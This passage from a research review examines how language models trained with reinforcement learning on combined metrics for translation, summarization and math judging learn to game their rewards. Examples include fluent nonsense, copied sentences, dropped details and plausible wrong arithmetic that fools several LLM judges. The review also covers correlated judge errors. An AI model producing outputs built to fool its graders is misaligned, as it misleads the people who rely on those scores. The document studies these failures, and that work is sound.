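| 15 | 19.6 | −5.15 | 72.9 |
| 20 | 19.7 | −5.27 | 72.5 |
| 25 | 16.7 | −5.35 | 71.1 |

MetricX is best at a weight of 0, XCOMET at 5 and spBLEU at 20. The paper uses 20 because spBLEU follows fixed rules, whereas training on one neural metric may inflate scores on others. The argument is reasonable, but it means trusting spBLEU over the other two metrics. A weight of 5 would have given 80 percent of the spBLEU gain and the highest XCOMET score. At 25, all three metrics get worse, most likely because the policy has begun to overoptimize word alignment, perhaps by translating word for word.

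Native speakers compared translations from the trained and the untrained LLaMAX for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42 percent of cases, rated the two equal in 34 percent, and preferred the untrained model in 24 percent. From English to Kannada, the shares were 51, 39 and 10 percent. The average score from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 over more than 1,400 translation directions. The improvement is therefore probably real. But the raters did not see translations from the model trained with only MetricX and the language check, so their preferences are not evidence that the mixture works better than a single metric with that check.

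### What other mixtures have shown

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compares several mixtures of three components for translation between Tibetan and Chinese: BLEU, an embedding-based reward for similarity of meaning, and a language check. BLEU with the language check reached a similarity score of 0.638, and adding the embedding reward lowered it to 0.618. The best result came from the embedding reward and the language check without BLEU. Removing the language check from the three-part mixture lowered the score to 0.231.

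That last figure is surprising, because BLEU should have prevented the collapse. Unlike WALAR's two scores, BLEU compares the output with a reference translation, and an output in the wrong language shares almost nothing with the reference. A likely explanation is that a model still learning a language gets BLEU scores near zero for most of its attempts anyway. Switching to another language then lowers its BLEU score very little and can raise the embedding reward by more, which increases the sum of the two. If this is right, a lexical metric protects least where the translations are poorest, and a language check has to be a separate condition.

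The study concludes that BLEU holds a policy back by pushing it towards the exact words of the reference. Its results are similar to those of *MT-R1-Zero*, although that paper seems to conclude the opposite. In both, adding BLEU to a neural reward lowered the scores that depend on meaning. WALAR's word alignment also slightly lowered XCOMET scores. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (2026) shows the reverse effect. It trained a model on COMET and LLM judges without BLEU, and the model's BLEU scores stayed below those of supervised baselines. The paper argues that BLEU undervalues free but correct translations. This is a fair criticism, which Yan and colleagues also made, but BLEU scores would also be low if the policy had started to game COMET and the judges. The low scores therefore can't be dismissed unless someone reads the translations.

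Some mixtures combine metrics that differ less than they appear to. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) trained two small versions of the translation model NLLB on the plain average of CometKiwi and LaBSE. LaBSE turns sentences from many languages into vectors, and its score is the similarity between the vectors of the source and the output. They included LaBSE to penalize fluent translations that are unfaithful to the source.

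They scored 5,060 translations with both metrics to show that the two are not redundant, and found a correlation of 0.528. But this correlation is between the metrics' scores, not their errors, so both could still overrate the same exploits. Neither metric has a reference or any information about the target language, so they share the weakness that ruined LLaMAX.

A better argument for the mixture comes from a test of how well the metrics ranked translations of known relative quality in each language. LaBSE alone ranked them best for Yoruba, which CometKiwi handles poorly, while the average of the metrics was best for Arabic and Belarusian. An equal mixture was a safe choice across languages whose best single metric varies, though not the best for every language.

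Training improved chrF++ for all 13 target languages, by 0.1 to 5.0 points with the larger model. In a small blind test of 50 sentence pairs per language, people preferred the trained model's Traditional Chinese in 68 percent of cases and the original's in 8 percent. For Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by less than 2 points, people's preferences did not differ from chance. The Chinese result may be a special case, because the original NLLB tends to confuse Traditional with Simplified characters.

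In one run of 10,000 steps without early stopping, the Tibetan translations fell from above 20 points on chrF++ to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Once all the outputs for a sentence had nearly the same reward, this division turned tiny differences into large updates, which pushed the policy into producing nonsense. Mixing metrics doesn't prevent this collapse, because it starts when both metrics give the outputs nearly the same scores. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did not train on either metric alone, so we can't tell from their gains what the mixture contributed.

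Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SSR-Zero*, combined an LLM judge with a neural metric. The judge is the policy itself, which grades its own translations from 0 to 100 without a reference. In the extended version, the reward in *SSR-Zero* is

own grade / 100 + COMET + format score,

or zero if the format is wrong. They found that the two sources of reward complement each other, and the extended version was their strongest model. There is a good reason to expect this. A policy that grades itself may overlook the mistakes it makes, and its standards can drift during training. COMET stays fixed and compares the output with a reference.

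Reward gaming can also be reduced without mixing metrics. *GRRM* (2026) reports severe reward hacking with two single scorers, one trained on pairs of translations and one that grades each translation on its own. Neither reliably distinguished a poor translation from an output that ignored the instructions. A judge that compared all the candidates for a sentence did penalize outputs that ignored the instructions. Showing the judge more of the relevant information may therefore serve the same purpose as WALAR's separate rule.

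### Five rewards at once

The most ambitious mixture belongs to TranslateGemma, a family of open translation models that the Google Translate Research Team (2026) describes in its *TranslateGemma Technical Report*. The team first trained Gemma 3 models on example translations and then applied reinforcement learning with five rewards:

| Reward | What it scores | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24-QE | Overall quality, as 5 minus the predicted error score | No |
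| AutoMQM | Individual errors, marked by a Gemma 3 model trained on MQM ratings | No |
| chrF, multiplied by 2 | Characters shared with a reference | Synthetic |
| Naturalness judge | Phrases that a native speaker would not write, marked by a prompted Gemma model | No |
| General reward model | Other abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions | Not stated |

AutoMQM and the naturalness judge score particular words, while metrics such as MetricX score the whole translation. The method combines them by adding the whole translation's advantage to each word's own advantage. For example, if the whole-translation rewards give a sentence an advantage of +0.5 and AutoMQM gives one mistranslated word −1, that word ends up with −0.5 and the other words keep +0.5. Training then discourages the mistake while still reinforcing the rest of the sentence. Finally, the method standardizes the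 totals across the training batch.

The automatic results are uniformly good. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the average MetricX error score fell from 4.04 to 3.09, and it improved in all 55 language pairs. COMET-22, which was not among the rewards, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. Professional translators then marked errors in ten directions, with these average totals:

| Direction | Gemma 3 27B | TranslateGemma 27B | Change at 27B | TranslateGemma 12B |
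|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Serbian | 10.4 | 8.7 | −1.7 | 15.8 |
| English–Marathi | 4.7 | 3.1 | −1.6 | 4.6 |
| English–Chinese | 7.4 | 6.3 | −1.1 | 8.4 |
| English–Swahili | 5.2 | 4.2 | −1.0 | 5.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 6.3 | 5.3 | −1.0 | 8.5 |
| English–Italian | 2.5 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 2.0 |
| English–Korean | 3.8 | 3.1 | −0.7 | 4.6 |
| English–German | 2.2 | 2.3 | +0.1 | 3.2 |
| Czech–German | 10.2 | 10.3 | +0.1 | 11.4 |
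| Japanese–English | 11.6 | 13.4 | +1.8 | 15.7 |

In human evaluation, the large TranslateGemma model beat Gemma 3 of the same size in seven directions, matched it in the two directions into German, and was worse from Japanese to English. These results show that the training did more than inflate the metrics, but the human gains were smaller than the metric gains. Averaged over the ten directions, the translators' error points fell by 9 percent, while the MetricX error score, which was measured on a larger test set, fell by 24 percent. From English to German, MetricX improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but the translators saw no improvement.

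The gap is wider for the 12-billion-parameter model. It scored better than the untuned 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on both MetricX and COMET-22, which the team highlights as a gain in efficiency. But the translators found the smaller model worse in seven of the ten directions and better in two. It averaged 7.9 error points, against 6.4 for the larger Gemma. The two evaluations used different texts and languages, which could explain part of the reversal. Still, one would expect this pattern if training had raised metric scores faster than translation quality, and COMET-22 did not detect it.

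The decline in Japanese-to-English translation came from mistranslated names, while other types of error became less frequent. Neural metrics are known to be weak at detecting wrong names, and Glushkova and colleagues found that lexical metrics help catch them. TranslateGemma's reward included chrF, a lexical metric, but a wrong name changes only a few characters of a long text, so it has little effect on the score. The metric also helps only if the reference has the name right.

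To make these references, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 128 translations of each source, and MetricX-24-QE picked the best ones. An output can therefore score well on chrF by resembling text that MetricX rates highly, and if MetricX overrates a certain kind of mistake, the references may contain it. Kovacs and colleagues had human raters check almost the same procedure with older models, and the raters found that it added errors instead of removing them.

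The other rewards overlap as well. MetricX and AutoMQM were both trained on MQM ratings, and AutoMQM, the naturalness judge and the policy are all Gemma 3 models. A fault from Gemma's pretraining could therefore affect both the policy's writing and two of its graders. As a result, the reward contains fewer independent checks than the three or four metric families it spans.

The report has no experiment that leaves out one of the five rewards or compares them with MetricX alone. It also doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the earlier training on examples, which could account for much of the improvement. TranslateGemma is nonetheless becoming a precedent. *CAT-Translate* (2026), a project on compact Japanese–English models, cites TranslateGemma's use of MetricX as a reason for making MetricX its main reward. It adds BLEU as an independent signal that rewards the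 correct translation of specific terms, and standardizes each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues proposed. BLEU is better suited as an independent check than TranslateGemma's chrF, if MetricX wasn't used to choose the references.

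## What has been learned from summarization?

Researchers were training summarizers on combined rewards years before anyone trained a translation model on BLEU plus CometKiwi. Their results are a useful second source of evidence, but a policy can game a metric in different ways when summarizing than when translating.

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of its source, so the qualities readers want in it conflict. Each added detail makes a summary more informative, but also longer and more likely to contain a mistake. A policy can therefore raise its consistency score, which measures whether the source supports the summary, by including fewer details.

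The reference summaries are also poor. XSum, a dataset of BBC news stories, uses the first sentence of each article as the summary of the rest, and that sentence often contains facts that appear nowhere else in the article. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) asked people to check 100 of these references. Only 23.6 percent of the ratings marked the reference as fully supported by the article. A lexical metric that uses such references penalizes a summarizer for omitting facts that were not in the text it was given.

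Copying is a further problem. A language detector can reject a translation that copies its source, but a sentence copied into a summary is in the right language and always consistent with the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, added random source sentences to summaries with known errors. Scores rose on four of the six consistency metrics they tested, often by as much as when a person corrected the errors. The exceptions were a prompted GPT-4o-mini and QuestEval, which generates questions about one text and looks for the answers in the other. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, had already found signs that reference-free metrics rely on word overlap and length.

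### ROUGE with and without a second objective

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small neural network to summarize news from CNN and the Daily Mail. Their reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the summary and the reference. They compared training on this reward alone with training on a mixture,

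loss = γ × ROUGE loss + (1 − γ) × likelihood loss,

where the likelihood loss is the ordinary word-by-word training loss that Yan and colleagues later added to BLEURT. They set γ to 0.9984, which looks extreme but partly makes up for the different scales of the two losses. Five people rated each of 100 summaries per model from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
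| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Its summary of a story about the racing driver Jenson Button begins with two sentences copied from the article and then breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." This summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the readable one from the mixture scored 44. The mixture kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated its summaries highest on both questions.

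This evidence is rare because people rated the same model trained with a single metric and with a mixture. However, the likelihood loss isn't a quality metric, so the result does not show that a second metric would have worked as well. Neither part of the mixture checks facts. The readable summary of the Button story confuses Button with another driver when it says he was someone's team-mate "in the 11 races in Bahrain".

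Newer models still produce nonsense when a single reward scores it highly. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a policy quickly learned to output empty lines and random characters because a reward model gave them high scores. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes repetitive and invented summaries that received high scores from the larger teacher model. Its remedy was a final training stage based on a second scorer, GPT-4.1, which chose between pairs of summaries.

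### ROUGE and entailment together

In *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018) combined metrics from different families. The first reward was ROUGE-L. The second was a version of ROUGE that gives more weight to important words, with weights from a classifier trained on the answers to reading-comprehension questions. The third was an entailment model's estimate of whether the reference supported each sentence of the summary. Because very short sentences scored misleadingly well on this third reward, Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied it by the length of the summary divided by the length of the reference.

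To avoid having to choose weights for the rewards, they used one reward for one batch of training examples and another for the next. All runs also included the likelihood loss. These are the results on CNN and Daily Mail articles:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 39.41 | 36.07 | 18.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 39.99 | 36.66 | 18.93 |
| Entailment | 39.53 | 36.44 | 20.15 |
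| Weighted ROUGE | 40.36 | 37.00 | 19.84 |
| ROUGE-L and entailment | 40.37 | 37.13 | 19.94 |
| Weighted ROUGE and entailment | 40.43 | 37.10 | 20.02 |

Alternating between ROUGE-L and entailment rewards gave a higher ROUGE-L score than training on ROUGE-L alone. Similarly, adding CometKiwi to a BLEU reward later raised BLEU in *MT-R1-Zero*. Adding entailment to the weighted ROUGE reward helped much less. The large rise in METEOR under the entailment reward may partly reflect longer summaries, since METEOR favours outputs that cover more of the reference. The length factor, as written, keeps growing even when a summary is longer than the reference.

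In a blind comparison of summaries of 100 articles, people preferred those from a model trained with weighted ROUGE and entailment rewards to those from an earlier system, by 55 to 34 for relevance and 54 to 33 for readability. They did not compare this model with one trained on either reward alone. The experiment also involved little optimization. Training on entailment raised the average entailment score only from 27.2 to 29.0 percent, so the policy had hardly begun to exploit that reward.

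### Entailment alone, and the loss of detail

Roit and colleagues optimized entailment much harder. They used the article itself, not the reference, to decide whether a summary was supported, which makes the reward a counterpart of quality estimation in translation. The reward was

(1 − α) × log P(the article supports the summary) + α × closeness to the original model.

They trained T5 models of up to 11 billion parameters on XSum. The table gives the results for the largest, with human judgments as percentages of positive answers. The two trained versions also used different sampling temperatures.

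| Model | Supported, according to the entailment model | Supported, according to people | Salient | Concise | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 63.9 | 27.3 | 61.6 | 35.0 | 21.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 70.6 | 45.3 | 20.1 |
| α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 78.0 | 61.0 | 17.7 |

The entailment model approved far more summaries than the human raters did, but the gap was almost as large before training. With α at 0.1, the model's approval rate rose by 31 percentage points and the raters' by 29, so most of the improvement was real. A single metric can therefore work well when the policy is large and the penalty for moving away from the original model is suitable.

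The summaries became 18 percent shorter, partly because the policy avoided mistakes by mentioning fewer details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict had changed during training with α at 0.2. In 27 of them the policy had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. For example, astronauts who had "landed in Florida" now "returned to Earth". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references, which Roit and colleagues treat as reward hacking. They suggest that a larger original model more reliably assigns low probability to uninformative summaries, which makes the penalty for diverging from it more effective.

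The same trade-off appears in longer texts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated an experiment that rewards long answers for supported claims. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on another test. The answers became less detailed, even though the reward favours more claims when precision is equal.

### Several dimensions from one model

If entailment doesn't penalize omissions, one response is to add a reward that does. Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They tried using the lowest of the four scores as the reward, and also tried using PCGrad to remove conflicts between the updates for each score.

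All four scores came from one model, UniEval, which answers a different yes-or-no question for each dimension. Scoring several dimensions can stop a policy from sacrificing fluency for consistency, but it cannot correct a fault in UniEval that raises all four scores, such as a bias toward a certain style. Mixing dimensions therefore differs from mixing metric families, which a reward can do even when it measures a single dimension.

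Ryu and colleagues checked the results with QuestEval and BERTScore, which were not part of the reward. The figures below are for BART-base, a small summarization model.

| Test set and training | UniEval average | QuestEval | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail, before | 0.867 | 0.594 | 0.877 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, lowest score | 0.885 | 0.555 | 0.896 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, PCGrad | 0.891 | 0.556 | 0.896 |
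| BillSum, before | 0.824 | 0.425 | 0.902 |
| BillSum, lowest score | 0.843 | 0.431 | 0.924 |
| BillSum, PCGrad | 0.842 | 0.428 | 0.924 |

On CNN and Daily Mail articles, training raised BART-base's UniEval score but lowered its QuestEval score by more than 6 percent. Before training, BART-base had beaten one of the two other fine-tuned summarizers on QuestEval, but afterwards it scored lowest of all the systems compared. This is what one would expect if the model had started to game UniEval.

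The rise in BERTScore is weak reassurance because Ryu and colleagues used only its precision, which measures how well the words in the summary match the reference, not what the summary leaves out. QuestEval also generates questions from the article and checks whether the summary answers them, so an omission can lower the score. But QuestEval is not very reliable either. Ramprasad and Wallace found that its scores hardly improved when people corrected the errors in a summary.

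The results on BillSum, a collection of US legislation, are better. QuestEval scores rose slightly for all three models tested, even though BART's summaries shrank from an average of 73 tokens to fewer than 40. Three experts rated summaries of ten bills, and both methods improved the average rating on all four criteria. With PCGrad, the rating for support from the source rose from 3.81 to 4.42, and the rating for conciseness rose from 3.76 to 4.75. But none of the criteria clearly penalizes omissions. Ryu and colleagues define even salience as whether a summary includes only the most important information. Nobody rated the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, whose QuestEval scores had fallen.

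A simpler reward, the plain sum of the four scores, failed in a different way. When they trained BART-large on it, fluency on BillSum fell from 0.864 to 0.465, while the other three scores rose above 0.91. This model was the least fluent of the BART-large versions but had the highest QuestEval and BERTScore results, so a developer relying on those two outside metrics would have chosen it.

Ryu and colleagues conclude that multiple rewards need special methods, but the sum may not be to blame. The average of the four scores fell from 0.864 to 0.809, so the policy ended up with a lower total reward than it started with. That looks more like unstable training than successful gaming. The sum also has four times the range of a single score, which weakens the penalty for leaving the original model. When they added the four training losses instead of the four rewards, the average rose to 0.878,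 close to the 0.886 of their two special methods. If each loss includes its own penalty, as in their PCGrad version, the two totals are

- adding rewards: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ − β × distance from the original model
- adding losses: r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ − 4β × distance from the original model

so the heavier penalty alone could explain why the second version remained fluent.

### Newer methods with the same limitation

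Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same four UniEval scores with GRPO. For each dimension, they subtracted the group's lowest score and added 0.1, then multiplied the results instead of adding them. Multiplying favours summaries with balanced scores. With only two dimensions, for example, a summary 0.2 above the lowest score on both would have the same sum as one 0.4 above it on one and equal to it on the other, but the products would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

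With UniEval as the only reward, summaries became so short that Song and colleagues had to add a length score, which compares how much the model shortens an article with how much human writers do on average. They blame the collapse in length on the instability of GRPO, but Ryu and colleagues also got much shorter summaries with PPO. UniEval may be the cause in both cases. Ryu and colleagues link the shortening to UniEval's relevance score, which a summary can raise by keeping only the most important sentences.

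On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the product raised the UniEval average to 0.943, compared with 0.922 for ordinary GRPO and 0.921 for GPT-4. Song and colleagues conclude that their model performs about as well as GPT-4. But their model was trained on UniEval, unlike GPT-4, and they measured quality only with UniEval and a score calculated from it.

An LLM judge can provide several scores in the same way. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, with Gemini 3 Flash grading quality and conciseness from 0 to 10. It weights each grade by its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch. A grade that hardly varies therefore counts for less, which reduces the noise that separate standardization can amplify. The total grade rose from 14.69 before training to 18.80 with separate standardization and 19.07 with the new weights. The same judge gave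 the final grades using the same instructions, so the gains could reflect better summaries or exploitation of the judge's biases. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which trains models to favour completeness or conciseness on request, does use a separate evaluation to look for reward hacking.

### Several metrics for one dimension

*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) instead combined two kinds of metric for consistency alone. SBERTScore compares the sentences of the summary with those of the source as vectors, and SummaC uses an entailment model. The summarizer wrote two similar summaries of each source, and each metric ranked them. Ye and colleagues trained the summarizer on these rankings with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred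 text more likely relative to the other. In one version, they discarded every pair that the metrics ranked differently, which removed 27 to 37 percent of the data.

They tested four summarizers on two datasets with two ways of generating the pairs, 16 combinations in all. AlignScore, another trained consistency metric, was the outside check. These are the averages over the 16 combinations:

| Metrics used to choose summaries | AlignScore |
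|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 80.7 |
| SBERTScore | 83.7 |
| SummaC | 84.4 |
| Both | 86.3 |
| Both, only where they agree | 87.8 |

Using both metrics beat the better single metric in 11 of the 16 combinations, and using only the pairs on which they agreed beat it in 15. Of the recent summarization studies, this one comes closest to testing whether a mixture is better than its parts. But like the other studies from 2025 and 2026 discussed here, it lacks a comparison with two metrics of the same kind. The benefit of agreement may also have little to do with diversity. Two metrics tend to disagree when the summaries are almost equally good, so discarding the pairs that a single metric scored almost equally might have helped too.

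AlignScore is not a fully independent check. Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding the meaningless phrase "the document discusses" raised both SummaC and AlignScore scores, while such additions barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The improvement in consistency is still probably real, since ChatGPT also rated more summaries as free of factual errors after training.

But when ChatGPT judged overall quality, the trained models won only 39 to 51 percent of comparisons with their earlier versions. It preferred the earlier summaries because they contained more detail. Ye and colleagues describe some of the lost details as unnecessary, and for some uses they may be. Still, the models became more accurate partly by saying less, as did the model Roit and colleagues trained with a single entailment reward. Both of the combined metrics were meant to check consistency, so their agreement did not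 guard against omissions.

A reward can also test for omissions directly. *SUMONE* (2026), a system that summarizes an AI agent's past work, has a second model reconstruct hidden parts of the history using the summary. An LLM judge scores how much of the original the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. These scores alone would favour summaries that keep almost everything, so the reward also penalizes length.

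## Can a model find weaknesses that all the metrics share?

Ye and colleagues' summarizers still dropped details when two consistency metrics had to agree, because neither metric penalizes omissions. A policy trained on several metrics might also learn to produce outputs that all of them overrate. Two experiments have tested this with LLM judges on school math problems, where a program can check the final answer. In both, LLM judges from several companies overrated the same wrong answers from the policy.

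### Training against several judges

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K using only the outputs of judge models as the reward. A judge is given the problem, the solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", but not the correct answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the judge assigns to "Yes". When the policy served as its own judge, accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, almost as fast as in training on the correct answers. But when training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising.

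They then used four judges: the policy itself and fixed copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, which come from other developers. The reward was

(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) / 4,

where each p is one judge's probability for "Yes". Averaging logarithms gives a single strong objection a lot of weight. If three judges give 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given 0.31, although the plain average of the probabilities is about 0.75. An output therefore had to convince all four judges to score well.

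With four judges, the reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still improved at first and then fell late in training while the reward kept climbing. Rentschler and Roberts plot this fall but don't report its size. The policy had settled on formulaic reasoning that most of the judges endorsed. In one published example of gaming, a customer has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The policy gives the answer as 12 before doing any arithmetic, misstates the current total as $18, and then writes 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

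This evidence covers only one family of metrics. All four judges are language models that read the same text and answer the same question, and one of them is the policy. There was also no comparison with four judges built from the same model, so it is unclear whether using models from different developers delayed the collapse.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested a stricter rule. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems without showing its reasoning, judged its own answers, and was then trained with DPO to prefer those it accepted. The share it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Zhou then had models from two other companies judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in the mildest of three runs. The last row is calculated from the first three.

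| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judgment) | 65 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76 | 92 |
| All three accept | 44 | 55 |
| All three accept, if their verdicts were independent | 24 | 47 |

Averaged over the three runs, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 44 to 65 percent. Before training, the judges' shared errors nearly doubled the number of wrong answers that all three accepted. After training, correlation mattered less because each judge accepted more wrong answers on its own. The policy had trained only on its own verdicts, so training had not rewarded it for fooling Llama or Gemma. Using the strict three-judge rule as the training reward did not help either.

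The damage depended on how often the policy was wrong to begin with. When it could reason before answering, it was right 84 percent of the time and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was 9 points, compared with 74 points without reasoning.

Exploits don't always transfer this well. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on single judges. They learned to write fluent wrong solutions, such as one that adds 5, 8 and 28 correctly set out in a row and gets 31. Wang then showed such answers to a Llama judge and measured

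(new acceptance rate − old acceptance rate) / (1 − old acceptance rate),

which is 1 if the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, so they hardly fooled Llama at all. Answers that had fooled the two stronger Qwen judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36, though the program that checked the answers had misread some correct ones as wrong. A weak judge may have many quirks of its own, whereas getting past a strong judge may take an error that any judge would find hard to notice. If so, better judges leave fewer exploits, but more of those that remain are shared.

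### Do different models make different mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 percent, while random choice would give 33 percent. Among 349 models on another, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42 percent, while random choice would give 13 percent.

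Models from the same developer agreed more often, but on the first leaderboard accuracy mattered much more. In the regression, two models from the same company agree about 2 points more often than two from different companies, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 13 points more often than two average ones. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because when the key is wrong, models that all give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake.

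Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models pick the same option, and expected agreement is the probability that independent models with the same accuracy would do so. If these are 0.7 and 0.5, the similarity is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with their accuracy. All nine judges tested gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B as correct more often than Llama-3.1-70B (71 percent against 67), although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice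 versions of the questions.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine judge models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 human labels. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The mean correlation between errors was 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different ones. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93, and asking all nine to reason first reduced it to 1.94. Ambiguous items explain little of the shared errors, since the nine judges amounted to only 2.67 effective votes even where at least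 80 percent of the humans agreed.

Chen, who proved that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group fails, models joint failure by supposing that a fraction π of questions defeats every language model. On the remaining questions, each model fails independently with probability a. The probability that all m fail is

π + (1 − π) × aᵐ.

With π = 0.05 and a = 0.2, it is 8.8 percent for two models and 5.2 percent for four. It never drops below 5 percent, because adding models shrinks only the second term. When the scorers are used as a reward, training can also increase π by making the policy produce more of whatever defeats every scorer.

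Joint failure was also more common when the models had to write their own answers. Chen tested recent models on 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without answer options. Without the options, there were ten questions that every model got wrong, and with them there were none. LLM judges graded the open answers, so some of the ten may be grading errors. Models can still be drawn to the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time, and that a vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3 versus 90.5 percent).

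Most of these figures describe models answering questions, not scoring translations. They are good evidence that a panel of LLM judges from different developers is less diverse than it looks, but we can't use them to estimate how often an LLM judge and chrF make the same mistake.

### How metrics come to share a weakness

Metrics built on the same pretrained model can inherit the same error from it. This probably happened with Yan and colleagues' related metrics, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed it for reward models. Choosing different base models reduces this risk, though the correlations across companies suggest that similar training text has much the same effect as sharing a base model.

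Metrics can also share weaknesses because they learned from the same human ratings. COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22, for example, can both miss errors that the raters overlooked or that the rated translations seldom contained. Wrong names and numbers may be such errors. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among sampled translations between English and German, and found that it was not sensitive enough to errors in names and numbers.

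Metrics that are otherwise unrelated can lack the same information, as MetricX and the word aligner did when neither received the name of the target language. Judges can also share weaknesses that come from the rubric or from the task of checking one. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that three stronger judges all rejected. The weak training judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong training judge, but the two made each type of error in nearly the same proportion. Both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer merely implied, and accepted text on the right topic that made the wrong point. Using a language model to classify the errors may have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

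A preference for fluent, plausible text may be the hardest of these weaknesses to avoid. Zhou models it by giving each wrong answer a plausibility and assuming that every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer. Suppose half the wrong answers look plausible and half don't, and each of three judges accepts 90 percent of the plausible ones and 10 percent of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of all wrong answers. If their verdicts were independent, 12.5 percent of wrong answers would pass all three. Because the judges favor the same answers, (0.1³ + 0.9³)/2, or 36.5 percent, pass instead. This rises to 73 percent if the policy learns to write only plausible wrong answers.

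Zhou proves that if a rule for combining such judges never turns an acceptance into a rejection when another judge says yes, it can't reject wrong answers plausible enough to convince all of them. The proof depends on every scorer favouring plausibility. A lexical metric with a good human reference doesn't, because a fluent mistranslation with the wrong words gets no credit for its fluency. The proof therefore supports adding a different kind of metric rather than giving up on combining them.

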